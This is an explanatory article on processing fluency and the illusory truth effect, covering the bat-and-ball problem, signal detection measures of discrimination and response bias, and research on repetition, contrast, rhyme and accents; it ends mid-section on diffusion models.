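# Processing fluency and the feeling of rightness: why easy, familiar and coherent answers seem true

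## What is processing fluency, and how does it affect confidence?

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, understand or recall something. Psychologists study it because people use that ease to judge whether something is right. A statement that reads smoothly tends to seem truer, and an answer that comes to mind quickly tends to seem correct, whether or not it is. Fluency is part of the study of metacognition, which examines how people monitor their own thinking and use what they notice to decide whether to think further.

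A short arithmetic problem clearly shows that an answer can feel right but be wrong. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10.

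People get the bat-and-ball problem wrong because 10 cents comes to mind so easily, not because the arithmetic is hard. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the problem the first item of a three-question "Cognitive Reflection Test" and reported that nearly everyone who avoids 10 cents gives the right answer. People also do much better on a version with more awkward numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately, so people work it out (the bagel costs 12 cents). Frederick also asked respondents what share of other people would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%, and those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%. Both guesses were far too high, but the people who had got the problem wrong thought it was easier.

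In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) asked 59 students at Heidelberg to rate, from 1 to 9, how sure they were of each answer on Frederick's test and on a general-knowledge quiz. The students were about as sure of their wrong answers on the test as they were of their right answers on the quiz, and a second study with 90 students found the same result. The students did have some sense of their errors, because they were more confident in their right answers on the test than in their wrong ones.

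The evidence is mixed on whether quick answers tend to be wrong and slow ones right. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe research in which most people who solved such problems after reflection had already given the correct answer under extreme time pressure or while doing a second task. They also describe studies of a verbal version of the test in which most correct answers did involve reflection. The bat-and-ball problem supports the narrower point that a quick answer can come with far more confidence than its accuracy warrants.

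### Forms of fluency

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* (2024) defines processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease or effort during mental work such as perceiving, categorising, recalling or deciding. Researchers usually divide it by the kind of work involved. Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing something, which is greater for black print on white paper than for pale grey print, and for a clean recording than for a crackling one. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping what something means, which familiar words and a coherent order of ideas both increase. Retrieval fluency is the ease of recalling something, which is greater when a name comes to mind at once than when it takes a minute's struggle.

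Text can be easy to see but hard to understand, like an insurance contract in large, crisp type, or hard to see but easy to understand, like a friend's scrawled note about dinner. For problems like the bat and the ball, researchers also use the term answer fluency, which *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (2023) defines as the ease with which a person can generate an answer. Ease can also be absolute or relative. A plain paragraph may feel unremarkable by itself but very clear after ten pages of jargon.

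Researchers cannot observe a feeling of ease directly. According to *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (2024), they usually measure how long a person takes to respond to a problem instead, and shorter times generally go with higher confidence. That correlation is weak evidence that ease causes confidence, because people tend to answer easy questions both faster and better. To isolate the effect of ease, experimenters change how easy a statement is to process without changing its content. The best-known method is repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect.

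### Monitoring and control

The most widely used explanation of why ease affects confidence comes from a framework in *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), which builds on earlier research into memory. The framework divides thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person does the work itself, such as reading a map of the Paris Metro and memorising the station where they must change trains. At the meta level, the person keeps track of how that work is going and adjusts it. For example, a traveller who feels unsure of remembering the station takes the map along.

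Ackerman and Thompson compare the monitoring and control of thinking to a thermostat. A thermostat passively registers the air temperature and, when it crosses a certain point, signals the furnace to start or stop. Similarly, monitoring runs in the background and produces a sense of certainty or uncertainty, and control is the response to that sense. People act on an answer when they feel confident, but when they feel unsure they hesitate, look for more information or try another approach. If they feel the problem is beyond their ability, they may ask for help or give up.

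A thermostat has a sensor that responds to temperature, but people have no sensor that responds to the accuracy of their own answers. If they had one, they would never be confidently wrong. According to Ackerman and Thompson, people instead infer how well they are doing from cues. A cue is anything a person uses, knowingly or not, to infer that a claim is true or an answer correct, such as how quickly the answer came, how familiar the topic is, or the absence of any rival answer. Confidence is therefore like the reading of a thermostat mounted beside a warm lamp, which still controls the furnace but partly reflects the lamp's heat.

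How much a cue misleads people depends on its validity, or how well it separates true claims from false ones in a given environment. Conflict between answers is a valid cue. Problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind are harder than problems that suggest only one, and people are rightly less confident about them. But people also judge anagrams to be easier when they can pronounce them, although these are harder to solve than unpronounceable ones. Ackerman and Thompson give the example of two anagrams of "whine", the pronounceable HIWEN and the unpronounceable HNWEI.

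Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, describe a student walking out of an exam who expects a good mark if it felt easy and a bad one if it felt hard. The mark is sometimes a surprise, but feelings of ease or difficulty are right often enough that people rely on them by instinct.

People usually don't realize that fluency is affecting their confidence. Researchers widely assume that a person can feel certain without knowing why, although Ackerman and Thompson note that people's explicit beliefs about their own thinking also play some part. This is why the bat-and-ball problem misleads people. The answer "10 cents" comes quickly, with no obvious competitor, and the person has a strong sense that it is correct (psychologists call this the feeling of rightness), so they never start the check that would take five seconds.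 The price seems obvious to them, and they don't notice that it seems obvious because it came to mind quickly.

Confidence matters because it affects whether people act on their judgments. Ackerman and Thompson describe studies in which participants decided whether to act on a judgment, for example by giving a treatment for a fictitious disease. Confident participants acted in line with their decisions whether or not the decisions were accurate. People thus tend to act when they should not if they are overconfident, and to hold back when they are right if they are underconfident.

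### Calibration, discrimination and response bias

The claim that ease raises confidence is still too vague to test, because a judgment can go wrong in more than one way. It helps to distinguish three properties.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct. *Discrimination*, sometimes called sensitivity, is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show that a person can have one without the other. Someone who correctly estimates that they got 75% of the items on a memory test right, but has no idea which ones, has perfect calibration and poor discrimination. Someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 60% in every wrong one has perfect discrimination but is poorly calibrated,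 because 60% is far too high for answers that are never correct.

*Response bias* is a general tendency to say "true" or "correct". It is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An examiner who passes nearly everyone has a strong response bias, and may or may not be able to tell good candidates from bad.

An example with invented figures shows how smoother wording can lead a judge to accept more answers, without any change in the judge's ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones. A judge reads 200 answers, 100 correct and 100 wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. When the wording is plain, the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones. An editor then smooths the prose without changing the substance, and a judge of the same ability accepts 84 of the correct answers and 69 of the wrong ones. The *false acceptance rate*,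 which is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct, rises from 50% to 69%.

Has the judge become worse at telling right from wrong? Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions under noisy evidence, measures discrimination with a quantity written *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(share of correct answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a bell curve. It converts 50% to 0, 69% to about 0.5, and 84% to about 1.0. *d*′ is therefore 0.5 with both plain wording (0.5 − 0) and smooth wording (1.0 − 0.5).

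| | Plain wording | Smoother wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 100 | 69 | 84 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 50 | 69 |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accepted answers in total | 119 | 153 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 42% | 45% |

Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of plausibility that can be placed on a numerical scale. Impressions from wrong answers scatter around 0, those from correct answers scatter around 0.5, and the judge accepts anything above 0. Smoother wording adds 0.5 to every impression, so the gap between the two groups stays the same, but the judge accepts more answers from both. The acceptance rates would be the same if the impressions had not changed and the judge had lowered the threshold by 0.5, so we can't tell from those rates alone which happened.

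A *d*′ of 0.5 is low. For comparison, *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* uses a hypothetical example in which people accept 80% of the good items and 40% of the bad ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.1.

With the new wording, the judge accepts 15 more correct answers and 19 more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises by only three percentage points, because the judge also accepts more correct ones. If nine answers in ten were correct to begin with, that share would go from about 7.5% to 8.4%. In either case, the number of wrong answers accepted rises by 38%. Whether the change is harmful overall depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) points out that observers can adjust their bar to suit the consequences of different outcomes. Someone who loses a great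 deal by rejecting a correct answer may want a low bar, but the judge in the example did not choose one.

To illustrate calibration, suppose the judge estimates that the accepted answers are, on average, 58% likely to be correct for the plain versions and 65% for the smooth ones. The actual rates are 58% for the plain versions and 55% for the smooth ones. The judge is well calibrated on the plain versions but overconfident by ten points on the smooth ones, although discrimination is the same for both.

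This reasoning assumes that the impressions from both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, which makes *d*′ independent of response bias (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*). The assumption is often tolerable when people judge things in the world, including other people's answers. It fails when they rate confidence in their own answers, for which Fleming and Lau recommend other measures. They also warn that simpler statistics, such as the correlation between confidence and accuracy, shift when only the bias has changed. A change in wording may not make right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount. If it did more for the wrong ones, *d*′ would fall as well, and the judge really would be worse at telling them apart.

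A teacher with an answer key can mostly ignore how easily an answer reads. Many people have no such key, such as a manager signing off an engineer's report, a patient weighing a specialist's explanation, or someone asking an AI system about a field they never studied. *The convergence paradox* (2026), a paper on generative AI, observes that people treat ease of processing as a cue to truth, and that material built on a familiar template tends to be easy to process. The less these readers can check, the closer their discrimination (their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones) comes to zero. At zero, they accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, and how often depends only on their response bias, which is their general tendency to accept answers.

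## How much truer do statements seem when they are repeated?

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process but adds no evidence for it. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, reported that people still rate repeated statements as truer. They gave people 60 statements on topics including politics, sport and the arts, and asked them to rate how sure they were that each one was true or false. They chose statements that sounded plausible but that few college students would know. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, quote another false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies.

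People rated how true statements seemed in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. The rise was therefore not simply due to participants becoming more trusting over the month.

Most later experiments use a shorter design with two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read statements while doing another task, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the average truth rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Researchers usually rotate the statements, so that each one is old for some participants and new for others, because the old statements might otherwise just have been more plausible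 to begin with.

### The average effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. The estimated average effect, corrected for bias, was *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The analysis excluded studies that showed a statement several times before the test, so this estimate is for a single earlier exposure.

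*g* is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which lets researchers compare experiments that used different rating scales. If the ratings follow bell curves, a *g* of 0.37 means that the average rating for repeated statements is higher than about 64% of the ratings for new ones. In an experiment from Hassan and Barber's *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, so a *g* of 0.37 would be a difference of about a quarter of a point.

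The estimate would have been higher without the correction. Small studies give noisy results, which should scatter on both sides of the real effect, but most of the small studies that Ye and colleagues collected had positive, statistically significant results, and few had null results. One likely reason is that null results went unpublished, although small studies can also differ from large ones in other ways. Ye and colleagues therefore modelled how the effect changed with each study's precision and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. They warn that this method becomes less accurate when studies differ from one another as much as these do.

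In the previous meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) covered 51 studies and estimated the effect at about 0.50 for the same comparison of repeated with new statements. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned to update it, but they judged the published record too incomplete for a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature and catalogued it instead in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. They found that 23 of the 51 studies had reported no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues had filled them in from the other studies.

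Ye and colleagues were also missing standard deviations, for 136 of their 366 effect sizes. They filled these in too, but also checked how their guesses affected the estimate, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. The fall from 0.50 is probably partly due to the bias correction, but the newer studies also used different materials and tasks, so it is hard to say how much.

A better check on publication bias is a study that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) was such a study, with 567 British adults. On a truth scale from 1 to 7, participants gave repeated statements an average of 4.51 and new ones 4.13. About 85% of participants rated the repeated statements higher on average, compared with the roughly 50% expected if repetition had no effect. The effect is clearly real, but its size is uncertain.

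The size of the effect varies a great deal between experiments. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, larger than the average effect itself. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one in five would be below zero. That is plausible because the pool includes experiments that told participants during the exposure phase that a statement was false, and repeated statements then tended to seem less true than new ones. Some of the variation may also come from dividing by standard deviations that differ between studies.

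Two gaps in the evidence make it harder to apply to everyday life. Only 5 of the 366 effect sizes come from experiments in which one group rated only repeated statements and another group rated only new ones. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so there is little direct evidence on what happens when people have no new statements to compare with the repeated ones. The second gap is that almost all the research took place in Europe and North America.

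### Which statements benefit from repetition

Ye and colleagues also calculated averages for different kinds of material. The figures in the table are not adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| Material | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
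| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Same meaning, different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |

Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repetition on true and false statements after allowing for other features of the studies. Fazio, Pillai and Patel found the same thing outside the laboratory in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*. They texted trivia statements to 435 people in the United States for 15 days, then asked them to rate the truth of each one from 1 to 6. Participants could tell true from false to some extent, giving true statements an average of 4.81 and false ones 3.87, but repetition raised both ratings by about the same amount.

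Repetition therefore seems to change response bias rather than discrimination, as smoother wording did in the earlier example of a judge reading 200 answers. Whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate depends on how many of the repeated statements are true.

Rewording a statement did not appear to weaken the effect, though this result is less certain because it rests on 16 effect sizes. A person who reads a claim in one article and a reworded version in another may well find it more believable the second time. The effect was also similar for written and spoken statements, and for online and in-person experiments.

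News headlines are the main exception. Ye and colleagues suggest that the format of social media posts may make readers more careful. They also point out that researchers usually choose trivia statements that people are unsure about, but many studies of headlines didn't choose the headlines this way. If people already think a headline is obviously true or false, repetition has less room to change their rating.

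Research on conspiracy theories has the same difficulty. Béna and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy theories, but their participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) tried to remove this difference by pairing 36 conspiracy statements with 36 false trivia statements that people had rated almost exactly as plausible. For example, a claim that a conspiracy killed John F. Kennedy was paired with a claim that "Scarface" was the nickname of a criminal called Gotti.

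They then showed half of the statements to 296 American adults, and asked them to rate all 72 from 1 to 6. Repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91, and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant in the planned analysis (*p* = .061), but just reached significance in a second one (*p* = .044). A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference, but by odds of only 1.7 to 1. Plausibility thus seems to explain much of the fourfold gap, though the data are too weak to rule out a smaller difference between conspiracy statements and trivia.

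### Very implausible statements

Dechêne and colleagues thought in 2010 that repetition makes statements seem truer only when people are uncertain, because people who know the answer would use their knowledge instead. Pennycook and colleagues seemed to confirm a limit of this kind in 2018, when they found no effect for absurd statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square".

The other possibility is a floor effect, in which repetition increases belief but the measurement doesn't detect it. Suppose that people's impressions of a statement follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that people answer "true" when their impression is above 0, and that repetition adds 0.2 to every impression. For a statement that people are unsure about, with an average impression of 0, the share of "true" answers rises from 50% to 58%. For an absurd statement with an average of −2.5, it rises from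 0.6% to 1.1%. Belief changes by the same amount in both cases, but most experiments would not detect the second change.

*Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) got around this problem by using a finer scale, from −50 ("definitely false") to 50 ("definitely true"), and by showing the repeated statements five times instead of once. All 16 statements were highly implausible, such as the claim that elephants run faster than cheetahs. The 232 participants rated the new statements −43.6 on average and the repeated ones −41.2. The effect was small (*d* = 0.28, a measure similar to *g*) but statistically significant, so repetition can make even absurd statements seem slightly truer. On average, though, participants still rated the repeated statements as almost definitely false.

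Lacassagne and colleagues also found that only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer on average, while 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them as less true. They suggest that some people may treat the familiarity of an absurd claim as a sign that it is false, but the evidence for this is weak. The participants who showed no difference gave both kinds of statement an average of −49.7, which is practically the bottom of the scale and left no room for an effect in either direction. Some people will also rate repeated statements lower by chance, and a group selected for doing so will always show a negative average effect.

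The floor effect therefore explains at least part of the earlier null result. No one has proven that repetition adds the same amount of belief to every statement, since a gap of 2.4 points near the end of a 100-point scale is hard to compare with a gap in the middle of a 6-point scale. The dispute matters little to a person judging a single claim, because a few repetitions can sway someone who is undecided but can't make an absurd claim seem true.

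### Number of repetitions

People often hear the same claim many times, but most experiments repeat it only once. Hassan and Barber showed participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, asking each time how interesting they found the statement. A week later, participants rated the truth of those statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The final samples were small (51 and 57 people), and all the statements were true.

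| Times seen in the first session | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points. The next eight added 0.52, or about 0.065 each, and the 18 after that added 0.09, or 0.005 each. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. On such a curve, each doubling of exposures adds the same amount, so going from 8 to 16 raises the rating as much as going from 1 to 2. Hassan and Barber note that the curve never quite levels off, but they found no significant increase beyond nine exposures.

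In the text-message study, Fazio and colleagues also found a logarithmic rise, up to 16 viewings spread over about two weeks. Sending a statement every few days rather than on consecutive days made no detectable difference. However, the messages on consecutive days all came just before the final test, so the benefit of recent exposure may have cancelled out a benefit of spacing. They also simulated the experiment with a computer model of memory. The model matched the curve only when they assumed that people store each repetition less completely than the last, perhaps because they pay less attention to things they have already seen, which the researchers present as one possible explanation.

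In an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues, participants rated statements in six sessions, but perceived truth did not increase significantly after the second exposure. Hassan and Barber think the later increases were too small to detect. Fazio and colleagues point to a difference in method: Arkes and colleagues asked for truth ratings every time, and thinking about accuracy early on may reduce the effect.

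Repetition can also backfire if people notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, who said between one and seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition directly increased belief in the claim, but it also reduced belief indirectly by making readers suspect an attempt at persuasion and trust the founder less. The trivia experiments gave participants no such reason for suspicion, so their results may overstate what a politician or an advertiser gains from repeating a claim many times.

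### How long the effect lasts

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and the time between exposure and test. But they were mostly comparing separate studies that had different participants and tasks. Experiments that varied the delay directly had conflicting results. One found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, while another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week.

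Henderson, Simons and Barr designed their study to settle this. Participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. They then took four tests, one immediately and the others after a day, a week and a month. Each test mixed 16 of the original statements with 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. The gap between repeated and new statements, on the 7-point scale, was:

- 0.68 points immediately
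- 0.39 points after one day
- 0.27 points after one week
- 0.14 points after one month

The effect of repetition was statistically significant every time, but it shrank by four-fifths within a month, and more than half of that drop came on the first day. Ratings of new statements rose only from 4.12 to 4.14, so the gap narrowed mainly because ratings of repeated statements fell.

Ye and colleagues did not find such a steady decline when they pooled the literature. Their averages were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer. Studies with different delays tend to differ in other ways too, so these averages are a poor guide to the effect of delay itself. Henderson and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the same people did the same task at all four delays, though it needs repeating with material other than trivia. Its exact figures may not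 carry over to other experiments. After one exposure and a week's delay, Hassan and Barber found gaps of 0.51 and 0.62 points on a shorter scale, about twice the 0.27 that Henderson and colleagues found.

### Confidence in the judgment

A person can rate a statement as truer yet feel less sure of their verdict, for example by moving from "probably false" to "possibly true". Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, measured truth judgments and confidence separately. They reanalysed two earlier experiments and ran a new one, with 247 participants and 29,490 judgments in total. Participants sorted statements by topic, waited ten minutes, and then judged 30 of these statements and 30 new ones as true or false, rating their confidence from 1 to 6 after each judgment. A week later they did the same with another 60 statements, half of them from the original session.

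Repetition raised confidence in all three data sets. After ten minutes, people were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.62 points more confident about repeated statements than about new ones. After a week, the differences were smaller (0.27, 0.30 and 0.15) but still statistically significant.

Whether a statement was true had no systematic effect on these results. It mattered in only one analysis of one data set, where people were more confident when they correctly called a statement true. People thus became surer of their judgments about repeated statements without learning anything that would help them answer. Half of the statements were true and half false, so saying "true" more often would not have made the judgments more accurate overall.

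Repetition also made people more confident when they judged a statement to be false. After ten minutes, this increase was 0.41 points in two data sets and 0.23 in the third. If familiarity worked only as a sign of truth, it should have made people less sure of a "false" verdict. The ease of processing a familiar statement seems to add some confidence to whatever verdict a person reaches.

Repeating a statement can make people who judge it false more confident in that verdict, and Stump and colleagues suggest that this could make corrections counterproductive. A person who rejects vaccines might hear repeated statements about their benefits, judge them false, and become more certain each time. Their experiments did not test this, since they used neutral trivia and German university students with no stake in the answers. After a week, repetition no longer significantly increased confidence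 in "false" verdicts in any of the three data sets, but it still increased confidence in "true" verdicts.

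## Why does ease pass for truth, and when is that reasonable?

Most psychologists explain the illusory truth effect by the ease that repetition produces. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) set out this account in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. A statement is easier to process the second time someone reads it. The reader feels the ease but doesn't know where it comes from. Because they are trying to decide whether the statement is true, they treat the feeling as evidence and lean towards "true".

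Repetition could also work through memory. Someone who remembers hearing a claim before may conclude that several people believe it and that it is therefore more likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1992 experiment in which Begg and colleagues tested memory against fluency. Half of the statements came from a man and half from a woman, and the researchers told participants that everything one of them said was false. Participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than new ones. If they had remembered who made those statements, they would have rejected them.

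This doesn't fully isolate the feeling of ease, because a person can remember a statement and forget who said it. Knowing that a statement was repeated may be enough to make it seem truer. In *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach found this effect when they merely told people that a statement had been repeated. A cleaner test of the fluency account is to make statements easier to process without repeating them.

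### Ease without repetition

If ease itself makes a statement seem true, anything that makes the statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even at first reading. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list several things that have this effect in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, including legible handwriting and a speaker's familiar accent.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested colour contrast by showing 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones true more often than that. The difference was small (*d* = 0.13), about a quarter of the effect that Dechêne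 and colleagues estimated for repetition.

Some researchers have argued that ease matters most when it is surprising. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment in which Whittlesea and Williams showed people real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. People read the real words most easily, but they were most likely to falsely "remember" non-words like HENSION, apparently because they didn't expect a meaningless word to read so smoothly. In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported that colour contrast had an especially strong effect on judgements of truth when an easy-to-read statement followed a run of harder ones.

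This result has not held up well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two online studies, one of them preregistered. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours made reading easier. But neither high contrast nor a sudden switch to it made statements seem truer. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

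Rhyme also makes a sentence easier to process. Brashier and Marsh (2020), in *Judging Truth*, describe a study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people found "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Each person saw only one version of a saying, so nobody could compare the two. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers told people to separate the poetic form from the content. Mirrored structure seems to have a similar effect. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2022) found that statements like "Beauty is truth, truth beauty" seemed more accurate, which supports the general idea, though it isn't a direct replication of the rhyme study. Ease may not be the only reason rhyme works. Rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people may trust proverbs as old wisdom.

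*Make It Short and Easy* found that people judged online sellers with simple usernames more trustworthy than sellers with complicated ones, even after accounting for the sellers' actual reputations. Such findings about pronounceable names are only indirect evidence that ease passes for truth, because trusting a seller is different from believing a claim, although the two often go together.

The effect of photographs has replicated more reliably. Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment in which Newman and colleagues showed people claims such as "The first windmills were built in Persia". Half came with a photograph that provided no evidence, such as one of a windmill in a nondescript field. People were more likely to call those claims true, which was a change in response bias. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* reports several replications, using claims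 such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", shown with a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts.

The photograph has to be relevant, though. A picture of a lizard beside a claim about the mercury in thermometers made people more likely to say "false". Photographs made no difference in the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, where participants could see whether each statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, and relied entirely on that.

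It is unclear whether photographs make claims seem true through ease. Brashier and Marsh discuss them separately from ease, as a case of people relying on what is usually true. Most things people see are real, so a picture may seem like evidence for a claim even when it proves nothing about it.

The research on foreign accents has had the most trouble. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (2010), Lev-Ari and Keysar reported that people judged trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" less true when they heard them in a foreign accent. Prejudice seemed an unlikely explanation, because participants knew the speakers were only reading statements provided by a native speaker. Participants who were made aware of why the speech was difficult could correct for a mild accent but not a heavy one.

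Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, used nearly the same method and did not find the effect. Their 65 listeners heard 48 statements, divided equally between a native English speaker and native speakers of Brazilian Portuguese and Korean, and judged all three equally truthful. In another experiment, 60 people heard spoken product reviews and estimated what each product should cost. A separate group had rated the foreign speakers much harder to understand (3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.05 for the native speakers), but the accent did not affect the estimates. The estimates did depend on whether the review was positive or negative, so people were listening.

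Souza and Markman also played statements over background noise, which made them harder to understand but no less believable. But these experiments had only 26, 12 and 13 listeners, and even the experiment with 65 could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Reber and Schwarz found for colour.

Later work has not restored confidence in the accent effect. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021), in *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, reported that practice at listening to an accent made its speakers more believable. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, closely replicated that study with Polish-accented English and found that neither the accent nor the practice affected belief or comprehension. If the accent didn't make the speech harder to follow, the fluency account does not predict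 less belief, so this failed replication counts more against the finding than against the theory.

Lorenzoni and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, varied both the speaker's accent and whether statements were repeated. Listeners rated repeated statements as truer, by a similar amount for foreign and native accents. Another group of listeners rated the foreign speakers less favourably as people, but the truth ratings did not show this bias.

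The fluency account predicts a reliable effect for all of these manipulations, but the evidence for most of them is much weaker than the evidence for repetition. In a doctoral thesis, Henderson came to doubt a related effect, that statements seem truer when worded concretely, and took this as a reason to be sceptical of other effects on judgments of truth. One possible explanation for this difference is that judgments of truth depend on meaning, and strong colours only make words easier to see, whereas repetition makes both the words and their meaning easier to process. The other is that ease is not the main cause of the repetition effect.

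### Links in memory

Unkelbach and Rom proposed an alternative, the referential theory, in 2017. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) illustrates it with the statement that Manfred von Richthofen, known as the Red Baron, was a German fighter pilot in the First World War. Reading the statement activates whatever the reader remembers about the Red Baron, the war and so on (the "references"), and the links between them. If some of the information is new, the reader forms new references and links. According to the theory, a statement seems truer the more references it has in memory and the better they fit together.

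A first reading leaves more of these links, so the next time the statement has more support and is easier to process. On this theory, ease and belief can rise together because both depend on the state of memory, so ease need not cause belief.

The referential theory fits several findings well. It gives no reason to expect colour or background noise to matter, since neither adds anything to memory. It also explains why repetition seemed to increase belief at least as much when the second statement used different words, in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. Brashier and Marsh describe experiments in which merely encountering a topic, such as the body temperature of hens, made people more likely to believe a detailed claim about it later.

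Other findings fit both theories. Garcia-Marques and colleagues had people read statements such as "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes open". A week later, statements that directly contradicted these, such as "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed", seemed truer than new ones. By then people had presumably forgotten the detail about the eyes. Crocodiles and sleep were still linked in memory, which fits the referential theory, but the familiar combination would also have felt easy to process.

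To tell the theories apart, researchers have to change ease without changing memory, as the experiments on colour, noise and accent did. Their mostly weak or null results favour the referential theory as an explanation of why repetition makes claims seem true. The results don't rule out a smaller effect of ease itself, and the two theories are compatible.

### What happens during a judgment

Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two limits and moves up and down until it reaches one of them. The person answers "true" if it reaches the upper limit and "false" if it reaches the lower one.

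Repetition could change three things in this model:

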